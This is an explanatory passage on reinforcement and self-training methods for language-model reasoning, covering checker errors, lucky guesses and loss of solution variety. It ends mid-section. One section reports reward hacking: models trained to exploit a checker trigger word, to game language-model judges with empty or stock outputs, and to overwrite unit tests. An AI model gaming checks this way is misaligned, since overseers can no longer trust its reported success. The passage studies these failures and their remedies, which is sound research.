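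Wrong solutions helped only when the training accounted for where they went wrong. Pairing correct and wrong solutions at random for DPO did not improve on the baseline. A wrong solution to 17 × 6 might start with the correct step "10 × 6 = 60" and continue with the wrong step "7 × 6 = 48". Comparing this whole solution with a correct one makes both steps less likely.

Setlur and colleagues instead sampled several completions from each step of a wrong solution to find the first step from which the model could rarely recover. They cut the solution off after that step and used the shortened text as the rejected response in the DPO pair. They prove that an idealized version of this method has the same best policy as AWR with a separate advantage for each step. In effect, they estimated advantages by sampling rather than by training a value network.

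The eightfold figure covers only the number of problems. Eight wrong solutions were also examined per problem, and if each has five steps and each step needs five completions, that adds 200 rollouts per problem. The gain in accuracy is also smaller than the eightfold figure suggests. In the baseline, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. At those rates, eight times as many problems cut the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. An error rate of 50% on MATH, for instance, would fall to 45%.

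Whole wrong answers can still be useful if the samples are fresh, as the method of Chen and colleagues, called negative-aware finetuning (NFT), demonstrates. If the old policy solves a question with probability p, its distribution of answers is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{old}} = p\,\pi^{+} + (1-p)\,\pi^{-}$$

Here π⁺ is its distribution of correct answers and π⁻ its distribution of wrong ones. Imitating correct answers moves the model toward π⁺. But π_old is known and p can be estimated from the rollouts, so any guess about π⁺ also implies a guess about π⁻. NFT puts the model being trained in place of π⁺ and fits the implied π⁻ to the wrong answers. The loss for one wrong answer is

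$$-\log\frac{1 - p\,\rho}{1 - p}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

At p = 0.25, halving a wrong answer's probability lowers this loss by 0.15, and doubling it raises the loss by 0.41. At the start of a batch, the push down on each wrong answer is one third as strong as the push up on each correct one, the same ratio as between GRPO's advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. Chen and colleagues prove that NFT and GRPO have the same gradient on fresh rollouts if NFT weights the questions as GRPO does.

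With unlimited samples and a perfectly flexible model, NFT would reach the same policy from the correct answers alone or the wrong answers alone. Wrong answers matter in practice because samples are limited. Imitating the few correct answers in a batch makes everything else less likely, including correct answers the model didn't happen to sample. Wrong answers give more precise information about which text should become less likely.

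NFT scored 51.7% with the 7B model and 59.2% with the 32B model. These scores were 3.4 and 6.4 points higher than with imitation alone, and about level with DAPO. Penalizing wrong answers too aggressively made the results worse. Giving hard questions more weight improved the results, and a STaR-style method can apply that weighting without using any wrong answers.

### Choosing a method for a budget

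*Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of finetuning for reasoning, ranks four families by the resources they need. Methods like PPO need the most, followed by those like GRPO, those like DPO and finally those like STaR. This is a reasonable order for memory and engineering effort, but other shortages favour other methods:

| What is scarce | A sensible choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
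| Labelled problems | GRPO on problems of mixed difficulty | It beat RFT by 8 to 11 points on at most 100 problems (Chaudhry) |
| Rollouts | A method that learns from wrong answers and reuses older rollouts, such as OAPL | OAPL matched a GRPO-trained coding model with about a third of the rollouts |
| Memory | STaR with several samples per problem, or NFT | Both can train with one copy of the model |
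| Running time | A*-PO, or RAFT++ for a short run | A*-PO took about half as long as PPO, and RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first |
| Tolerance for drift from the starting model | A policy gradient method that drops all-correct and all-wrong groups | It matched GRPO's accuracy at a lower KL divergence (Xiong and colleagues) |

GRPO without a KL penalty also needs only one network, so memory alone is not a strong reason to avoid it. STaR's practical advantage is that it can sample and train at separate times with ordinary software.

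The original APA is harder to recommend for checkable problems because it needs a value network and the evidence that it saves samples comes from experiments with preference rewards. A*-PO and OAPL keep APA's squared error but don't need a value network, and they have results on mathematics or code. APA remains a reasonable option if you want an advantage for each token and a fixed limit on drift.

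The share of rollouts that pass the filter is worth measuring before choosing STaR or RFT. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about weather data, accepts a rollout only if the answer is fully correct, the agent used the required tool and the output has the right format. A 4-billion-parameter model passed this filter 31.7% of the time and a 27-billion-parameter model 55.0%. At those rates, collecting 10,000 usable solutions takes about 31,500 rollouts with the smaller model and 18,200 with the larger one, before removing duplicates or capping the number per problem.

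For a first STaR run, four samples per problem is a sensible start, with more for problems the model rarely solves. New samples from the improved model are usually a better use of the remaining budget than more passes over the old ones. If accuracy levels off while many problems still have both right and wrong attempts, switching to GRPO would let the model learn from the wrong ones too.

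## When a wrong solution passes the check

A check on the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. STaR and APA then make the reasoning that preceded the guess more likely, so they can train a model on its own mistakes. The damage depends on how often bad reasoning passes the check and whether it passes more often than good reasoning.

### How guesses enter the training data

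Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts and gets all of those right. In the other 80%, it guesses the answer and writes plausible text above it. On questions with five options, 100 attempts produce 20 correct answers from sound reasoning and 16 from lucky guesses, so 44% of the solutions that pass the filter are unsound. With two options, guessing produces 40 correct answers and the unsound share is 67%. With a thousand possible answers, the share is under 1%.

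These solutions shape the next round. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a their success rate, and b the success rate of the other attempts, which take some shortcut such as guessing. If training makes the model's mix of reasoning match the mix in the kept solutions, the next share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of sound reasoning, s/(1 − s), by a/b. Starting from 20%, the share of sound reasoning changes as follows:

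| Success rates (sound / shortcut) | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 20% | 56% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 100% / 50% | 33% | 67% | 99.6% |
| 60% / 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% / 80% | 16% | 10% | 1.4% |

Bad reasoning fades if a is greater than b, persists if they are equal, and spreads if a is less than b, meaning the shortcut succeeds more often on the data. In the first row, the loop mostly corrects itself even though nearly half of its first training set contains unsound reasoning, which is fairly reassuring. Real runs change more slowly because training stops before the model fully matches its data. Both success rates also shift during the run.

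In the last row, accuracy rises from 76% to nearly 80% while sound reasoning almost disappears. Under this formula, accuracy never falls, whichever kind of reasoning spreads, so you can't tell from a rising accuracy curve which kind is spreading.

A shortcut can pass the check more often than sound reasoning if the answer key contains mistakes, or if the model remembers answers that it cannot derive. This can also happen on long calculations, where a sound method still leaves many chances for error.

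### The reasoning that STaR reinforced

On CommonsenseQA, where guessing scores 20%, Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, score about 30% without any reasoning. If 80% of attempts were unsound and used such a heuristic, and the other 20% were sound and reached the right answer, 55% of the kept solutions would be unsound.

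The STaR paper's appendix collects rationales that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Many are circular. One question asks what someone might get from learning about science, and the model's only argument for "increased knowledge" is that learning about science would increase knowledge. Another asks what happened to a singer whose foot caught on a wire. The rationale begins with the premise that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concludes that the answer is "stumble".

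The model also learned to copy hints. In some runs, the researchers left hints in part of the training text so that the model would not forget how to rationalize. One question asks where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the choices include an airport and a train station. The model wrote that people wait for flights at the airport, then answered "train station", the option the hint marked as correct. The check only compares the final answer with the key, so this response passes and a sensible argument for the airport would fail.

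Sampling at a higher temperature made STaR's models worse. The calculation above suggests a reason. Randomness can break a chain of sound steps but does little harm to a guess, so a higher temperature probably lowers s and leaves b unchanged.

Zelikman and colleagues also warn that STaR amplifies whatever helps the model solve the dataset, including social biases. Rationalization makes this worse because the hint can lead the model to biased answers it would not have reached alone. They report some encouraging examples in which the model ignored gender when it was irrelevant. In one, the model is asked where a woman should store her sunglasses, and its rationale is only that sunglasses are stored in purses. This example is weak reassurance because few people would give the same answer about a man.

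The main evidence on the other side is that the 20 crowdworkers preferred STaR's rationales to few-shot ones. Each worker saw only 10 questions, and the statistical evidence for the preference was modest (p = 0.039). Some of the improvement is real but shallow. For a question about where people go to gain knowledge, the few-shot rationale only states the answer, "university", while STaR's adds that universities are places where people go to learn. Other rationales got worse. The STaR model explained why a museum with narrow halls leads to crowding by writing about sore feet and wanting to go somewhere else. The ranking suggests that rationales improved on average, but it can't show how many unsound ones remained.

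### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) evaluates both the answers and the solutions of several models on 50 problems. In 21 cases, or 5% of the total, the answer was right but the solution was wrong. Some of the questions ask whether something is possible, so a model can correctly answer "no" through faulty reasoning.

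For a filter, the share of right answers that come from wrong solutions matters more, and it varied widely. It was 2 of 32 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 3 of 17 for GPT-4o, and 4 of 4 for the much weaker Mixtral 8x7B. The samples are small, but they fit the calculation. A weak model produces few sound solutions, so lucky ones make up more of what passes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step and ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer. The rate of false-positive solutions rose with problem difficulty. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model listed seven steps for a competition problem, including deriving a formula and simplifying it, carried out none of them, and then gave the correct answer, 245.

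Specialized math training seemed to matter more than model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with this training had a lower false-positive rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Sampling more solutions and choosing the best did not eliminate false positives. They affected pass@k most, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer by accident.

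Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the trained model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but it found a right answer with valid reasoning for only 26.7%. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the reasoning, and its judgments agreed well with those of human experts.

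Stronger models make the same errors less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which every correct answer from their own model had used bad reasoning. GPT-5 gave flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers to these questions, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Because the questions were selected for this problem, one would expect much lower rates on ordinary problems.

The models' guesses were better than random. Mang and colleagues had their model state an answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. Across four sets of problems, these included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of the problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

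The figure rose to 83% for problems with what the researchers call miracle steps, where a confused derivation jumps to the correct result. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized many answers during pretraining, though the evidence is only a correlation. The estimate of under 1% therefore applies only to blind guessing. If the model recalls the correct answer 30% of the time, a thousand possible answers protect against false passes no better than a five-option question for which the model has a good heuristic.

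### When the checker makes mistakes

So far, the checker has marked every final answer correctly. Real checkers make two kinds of error. Let e₀ be the probability of accepting a wrong answer and e₁ the probability of rejecting a right one. A wrong answer then earns e₀ on average and a right answer earns 1 − e₁, so the average reward for a true score r of 0 or 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = e_0 + (1 - e_0 - e_1)\,r$$

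Subtracting a baseline removes the constant e₀, but the difference that training can learn from is still scaled down by the factor 1 − e₀ − e₁. This factor is positive exactly when right answers pass more often than wrong ones. That is the same condition as a > b, applied to answers instead of reasoning.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Three of the measurements they collected show how much checkers differ:

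| Checker | Accepts wrong answers (e₀) | Rejects right answers (e₁) | Remaining signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, on MATH problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| A mathematics reward model, on calibration problems | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), these checkers recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that one widely used checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% of them were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, not the share of all correct answers that the checker rejects.

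Unit tests more often err by accepting bad programs. On MBPP's programming problems, the original tests passed 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of those were wrong. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

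In STaR, the two errors have very different consequences. Rejecting a correct solution wastes a rollout and may send a problem the model has already solved to rationalization, which replaces the solution with a rationale generated from a hint. Accepting a wrong solution puts it straight into the training data. Suppose the model solves 25% of the problems and the judge in the table checks its solutions. Of every 100 attempts, the filter keeps about 21 with right answers and 25 with wrong ones, so 55% of the training solutions have the wrong answer, compared with none under the rule-based checker. These figures don't count solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

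### Random errors mostly slow training down

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when a checker errs at random. If the factor 1 − e₀ − e₁ is positive, the model learns, though more slowly. If it is zero, training pushes the model neither way, and if it is negative, the model gets worse however much compute is used. Experiments on code matched this analysis. They also showed that false positives did more harm than false negatives when the factor was the same. At a factor of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 when trained with a clean checker.

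Some models tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces the factor to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, despite a higher factor of 0.4. The formula gives the direction of the average update, but a training run can still be unstable.

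A gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a checker works, because random rewards can also produce one. Random rewards make the factor zero, so the model should learn nothing from them. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH problems with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, whereas a Llama model could complete 3.8%.

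Wrong reference answers do steadier damage when they match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Y. Zhu and D. Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given, so that a familiar mistake scored higher in the update formula than sound reasoning. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

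### Models that learn to pass without solving the task

Checker errors are most dangerous when the model can trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python". The success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it. The formula explains both outcomes if sound reasoning succeeds less often than a trigger that always works but more often than one that works half the time.

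A shortcut also has to appear in the model's rollouts before training can reinforce it. If the model rarely writes the text that makes the checker accept a wrong solution, training runs for a long time without reinforcing the shortcut, and testing the checker on ordinary outputs would not reveal the problem.

The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has deliberately broken. One language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like careful reasoning, and a policy trained against it eventually wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Another judge could approve empty responses, and 5 of 10 training runs on MATH problems with that judge collapsed, mostly into writing nothing.

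Rule-based checkers can also be exploited if they check the wrong thing. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find a general rule that sorts examples into groups, but the checker tested only the labels. Some models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

A small amount of cheating in the finetuning data can be enough to lead a model to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues built a coding version of Countdown in which the model can overwrite the tests. They first finetuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the finetuning stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving.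 A STaR-like stage before reinforcement learning could introduce the same problem, because its filter can let cheating solutions through along with honest ones.

Faulty tests don't always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on MBPP's original tests. The training reward rose, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed about the same, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common over the run. Most of these errors were problem-specific, so the model had no general trick to learn. But the average hid the fact that close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

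### What APA adds

APA gets its reward from the same checkers, so all of these errors affect it too. Random errors multiply its advantages by 1 − e₀ − e₁. In the 17 × 6 example, "42" had an advantage of 0.16 and "48" had one of −0.64. The judge from the table halves these to 0.08 and −0.32, which has the same effect as doubling λ.

Longer training doesn't recover the lost improvement, because APA's target stays tied to the reference policy. With λ = 1, a model that chose between one right and one wrong answer, starting from a 25% success rate, settled at 48%. With the noisy judge, it would settle at about 36%.

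The value network is a second source of error. Suppose it wrongly predicts 0.9 after "48", when the true value is 0.1. With κ = 0, "48" gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.74 = +0.16, so APA reinforces the mistake even if the checker is perfect. The penalty goes to a later token, where the prediction drops.

A good value network can also penalize a bad step inside a successful solution, which probably helped APA remove more arithmetic errors than STaR on Countdown. But the network learns to predict the checker's reward, and a circular argument for the right option doesn't lower that reward as a wrong sum usually does. APA's training signal therefore doesn't discourage circular arguments any more than STaR's does.

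### Matching the remedy to the fault

Each remedy works on a particular fault, and most have had only one kind of test:

| Fault | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, flawed steps | Filter solutions by their steps as well | Average accuracy up from 63.7% to 67.1% for ReST-EM with Mistral 7B |
| Right answer, flawed steps | Reward the reasoning against a list of criteria | 71% fewer miracle steps |
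| Rules reject right answers | Ask a small model to review rejections | Up 2.6 to 2.8 points, for 6% more time per step |
| Judge accepts trick responses | Finetune the judge on known tricks | Average false positives during training down from 655 to 42 |
| Tests accept wrong programs | Audit the tests and repair the worst | About half of the false positives removed by repairing 18 sets of tests |
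| Answers are easy to guess | Ask for open answers | 44% unsound falls to under 1% in the calculation, if the model guesses blindly |

In *K-STaR*, Li and Zhang (2026) compared several relatives of STaR on two datasets of mathematics problems and two of commonsense questions. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and used it to filter solutions that had already passed the answer check. This extra filtering helped both RFT and ReST-EM, with both models they tried.

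Their own method, K-STaR, needs no such model. The language model first lists the facts or rules that a question requires, in several versions, and writes several solutions from each list. K-STaR picks the list that most often leads to the right answer. Among that list's solutions that reach the right answer, it keeps those whose facts and order of facts are most common in the others. K-STaR reached 70.4% with Mistral 7B, compared with 61.0% for STaR. However, these tests measured only final answers, and frequency is only a proxy for soundness, since a common mistake would also score well.

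In the same experiments, Mistral 7B scored 81.1% with STaR on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and 84.6% when finetuned on the answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, where answers are numbers, it scored 44.5% with STaR and 11.8% with answers alone. The Llama model showed the same pattern. Half of all guesses on yes-or-no questions pass the filter, so training on the reasoning that passes may do more harm than good.

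V-STaR, which Hosseini and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution is correct, instead of tightening the filter. The verifier trains on both right and wrong solutions, and at test time it picks the best of several attempts. This addresses a different problem from wrong solutions passing the check, since a single attempt may be wrong even when the model can solve the problem. Li and Zhang classify V-STaR as a method that judges only outcomes. Its verifier learns from answer checks, so it can learn their mistakes too, including a preference for solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

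A more accurate verifier may not improve training much. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify recognizes correct answers far better than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a score for how well a solution met criteria written for each problem, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, and they trained a small model to score solutions against them from 0 to 10. This change raised the share of AIME problems solved with valid reasoning from 26.7% to 62.6%, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Small slips that didn't affect the answer became more common, apparently because the solutions were longer and more detailed. Some of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than the criteria, and the comparison can't separate the two.

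Scoring steps with a network brings back the risks of a learned reward. Even among solutions with the top score of 10, 17.6% were unsound. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which using a process reward model as the main reward reduced a small model's GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%. It is probably safer to require a correct answer first and use the step scores only to choose among the solutions that pass, as the filtered version of ReST-EM does.

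Answer formats that are harder to guess take little effort to use but have had little direct testing. When a question has to be yes-or-no, you can ask five related ones together and accept the solutions only if all five answers are right. If the guesses are independent, only one set of guesses in 32 passes, and the unsound share of accepted solutions in the original example falls from 67% to 11%. Harder formats don't help against memorized answers, which require new problems.

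The simplest way to find out which fault you have is to read a random sample of the kept solutions. If 20 of 100 are unsound, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to decide whether to act. Repeating the audit late in training is useful because the model's outputs change, and looking at hard problems separately is useful because errors cluster. Khalifa and colleagues found that filtering the finetuning data by real success removed an inherited habit of cheating.

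### Do correctness rewards improve reasoning anyway?

Wen, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. They prove that, with large enough groups of rollouts, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average if it leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, which is again the condition a > b.

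The five-option example shows how the proof works. The average reward is 0.36. Before GRPO's scaling, a lucky guess gets an advantage of +0.64, the same as a sound solution, but four guesses in five fail and get −0.36. The average advantage of guessing is therefore −0.16, so training discourages guessing overall even though it rewards individual lucky guesses.

To test this, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. Suppose two of four attempts have the right answer but only one of those has correct reasoning. A random pair of attempts then contains at least one right answer 83% of the time and at least one fully correct solution 50% of the time.

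One study compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on correctness rewards. The pretrained model caught up when both had many attempts and only the final answer had to be correct. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorized answers can't explain the gap on that exam.

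Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model check the reasoning in each solution several times, and the lead held even when they required every verdict to be favourable. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves. The benefit was less clear on easier tests, and they saw none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Their own training run also shows the argument's limits. Correct reasoning became more common from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

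This may follow from the update formula. On an easy question, flawed reasoning may reach the right answer 95% of the time, so sound reasoning has almost no advantage over it. If 60% of the solutions are sound, ten more rounds raise that share only to about 71%. Rewarding correct answers therefore reduces flawed reasoning most on questions where it usually fails, and leaves much of it in place where it usually works.

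## When training narrows the model to what it already does

Training can go wrong even when every solution that passes the check is sound, because the model learns only from solutions it already writes. It has nothing to imitate on problems it never solves, and on the others it comes to use its common methods more often and its rare ones less.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 30% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 30% to 45%, but its pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, has fallen from 99.7% to 50%. The original model had a 1 − 0.7¹⁶ = 99.7% chance of solving each problem within 16 attempts, whereas the trained model will solve only the first.

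The trained model is better if you only use its first answer. The loss matters when a checker can pick out the correct answer from many attempts, as with formal proofs. It also matters for further training, because the model no longer produces any correct solutions to the second problem.

### How rare solutions disappear

Suppose that 19% of a model's attempts at a problem use a common correct method, 1% use a rare correct method, and the other 80% fail. Treat each method y as a single action with its own score z, which the policy turns into a probability as it does for tokens. The success rate J is 0.2, and its gradient is

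$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

The gradient is 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.152 for the common method's score and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for the rare one's. Both methods earn the same reward, but a policy gradient step raises the common method's score 19 times as much because the model uses it 19 times as often. The rare method's share of the correct solutions therefore shrinks with every step. If no method ever works, J and all the rewards are 0, so the gradient is 0.

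In theory, removing failed attempts preserves the ratio between a common and a rare solution method, which make up 95% and 5% of the training data. In practice, the number of samples is limited, so the rare method is often missing. Four attempts at a problem produce a correct solution by the rare method only 4% of the time, and 96 attempts do so 62% of the time. The original STaR, with one greedy attempt per problem, would never include it. Removing duplicates helps, because 96 attempts contain about 18 correct solutions by the common method and one by the rare method, and keeping one of each gives the methods equal weight.

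### What happens to pass@k

The early evidence was fairly reassuring. Havrilla and colleagues measured pass@96 on GSM8K for their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning, 2 epochs | 36% | 76% |
| Supervised finetuning, 4 epochs | 41% | 72% |
| Expert iteration, with samples from the 4-epoch model | 48% | 80% |
| PPO from the 4-epoch model | 44% | 77% |
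| PPO from the 2-epoch model | 43% | 80% |

More finetuning on the same human solutions raised accuracy but lowered pass@96. It also reduced the number of distinct correct solutions the model found in 96 attempts at a training problem, from 3.7 to 2.9. Expert iteration and PPO raised both accuracy and pass@96, which Havrilla and colleagues attributed to the greater variety of the model's own solutions. However, much of the gain in pass@96 only recovered what the extra finetuning had lost. They concluded that the models were not finding solutions that a lightly finetuned model would be unable to find.

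In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained Qwen and Llama models with versions trained by GRPO on correct answers, and ran similar tests on code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

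To check whether the starting models had reached the right answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had solved 25 of these. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them and the trained model for 23, so luck explains little of the result on that test.

A later experiment shows how training can first widen a model's reach and then narrow it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They then measured what share of those solutions the model found in 320 attempts per problem:

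| PPO step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The early gain probably came largely from learning the answer format, since the starting model used it in less than 3% of its responses. At step 275, the model's pass@256 was well below its peak at step 50 but still above its value before training, so whether training narrowed the model depends on which of these two points it is compared with. In a separate GRPO run, variety declined in the same way between steps 25 and 450.

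Zhou and Li also found that the variety was lost mainly at the start of solutions, where training changed token probabilities 16 times as much before the first arithmetic operation as after it. They then gave the trained model short openings that it rarely chose, such as "Let me try: 4 *". It completed a valid solution with the given opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the opening itself. The model from step 50 completed only 11.3% when given the same openings. So training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. On longer mathematics problems, they found that finishing the solution also became a bottleneck.

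### Which style takes over

Most pretrained models have undisclosed training data, so it is hard to know where a model's favoured method came from. *Echo Chamber* avoids this by training models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. Three of the datasets contained worked solutions, each in a recognizable style: short Python functions, code in a different format, and ordinary prose.

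During subsequent PPO training on GSM8K, a 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to Python functions within the first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. Agreement among samples also improved, and the most common of 64 answers was right about 5% more often, but pass@64 fell slightly by the end.

PPO sometimes moves a model to a less common or less accurate style. One model wrote 62% of its solutions in the second code format and 28% as Python functions, yet PPO moved it to the functions. After the researchers doubled the amount of the second format in the pretraining data, PPO moved the model to that format instead, although the functions were more accurate, and the final accuracy was lower. Model size also affects the result, since a model with a billion parameters moved toward prose when trained on data that had led the smaller model to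 Python.

Expert iteration shifts toward one style more slowly than PPO, which may preserve variety, but it was also much less accurate. Starting from a model pretrained on many Python solutions, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%.

### Can training reach anything new?

Yue and colleagues argue that current training does not create new reasoning patterns. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. The starting model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, but this test used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it only weakly supports a general claim.

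The paper contrasts this with distillation, in which a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts. The teacher's solutions can contain methods that the student would never sample, which explains the improvement.

A Qwen model improved greatly when trained with random rewards, which also suggests that training brings out skills a model already has. However, Llama and OLMo models improved little or not at all with random rewards.

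*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that training changed the model's final output probabilities but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

There are several replies. Wen and colleagues' result on the AIME, where the trained model stayed ahead once the reasoning also had to be correct, is one. Another accepts that pass@k falls but disputes what this means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training usually samples about eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already

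$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but can still reduce the variety of its solutions. (A success rate of 1/8 is only an estimate. A problem that the model solves 0.5% of the time produces a success in eight attempts 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%.)

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. The share of training weight on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, the model lost variety and gained almost no accuracy on single attempts. Average pass@1 on two hard tests went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

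They also tracked individual problems and found that some the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's. Every sampled solution to these problems is wrong, so this training can only work by making wrong solutions less likely. Xiong and colleagues found that training on groups of entirely wrong solutions did harm, but they measured average reward rather than pass@256.

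A model can also start solving new problems without learning any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to how errors compound over long solutions. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will then solve the problem in 0.013% of attempts, and has only a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem in 13% of attempts. It seems fair to call this a gain in ability, even though the model could already do every step.

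This suggests that part of the dispute is over what "could not solve" means. With unlimited attempts, almost any model would eventually write a correct solution, so the phrase always means within some number of attempts. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that training mostly improves selection when the starting model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

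### Overconfidence

A model can also become too sure of its answers. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting N answers into groups B_m of similar confidence:

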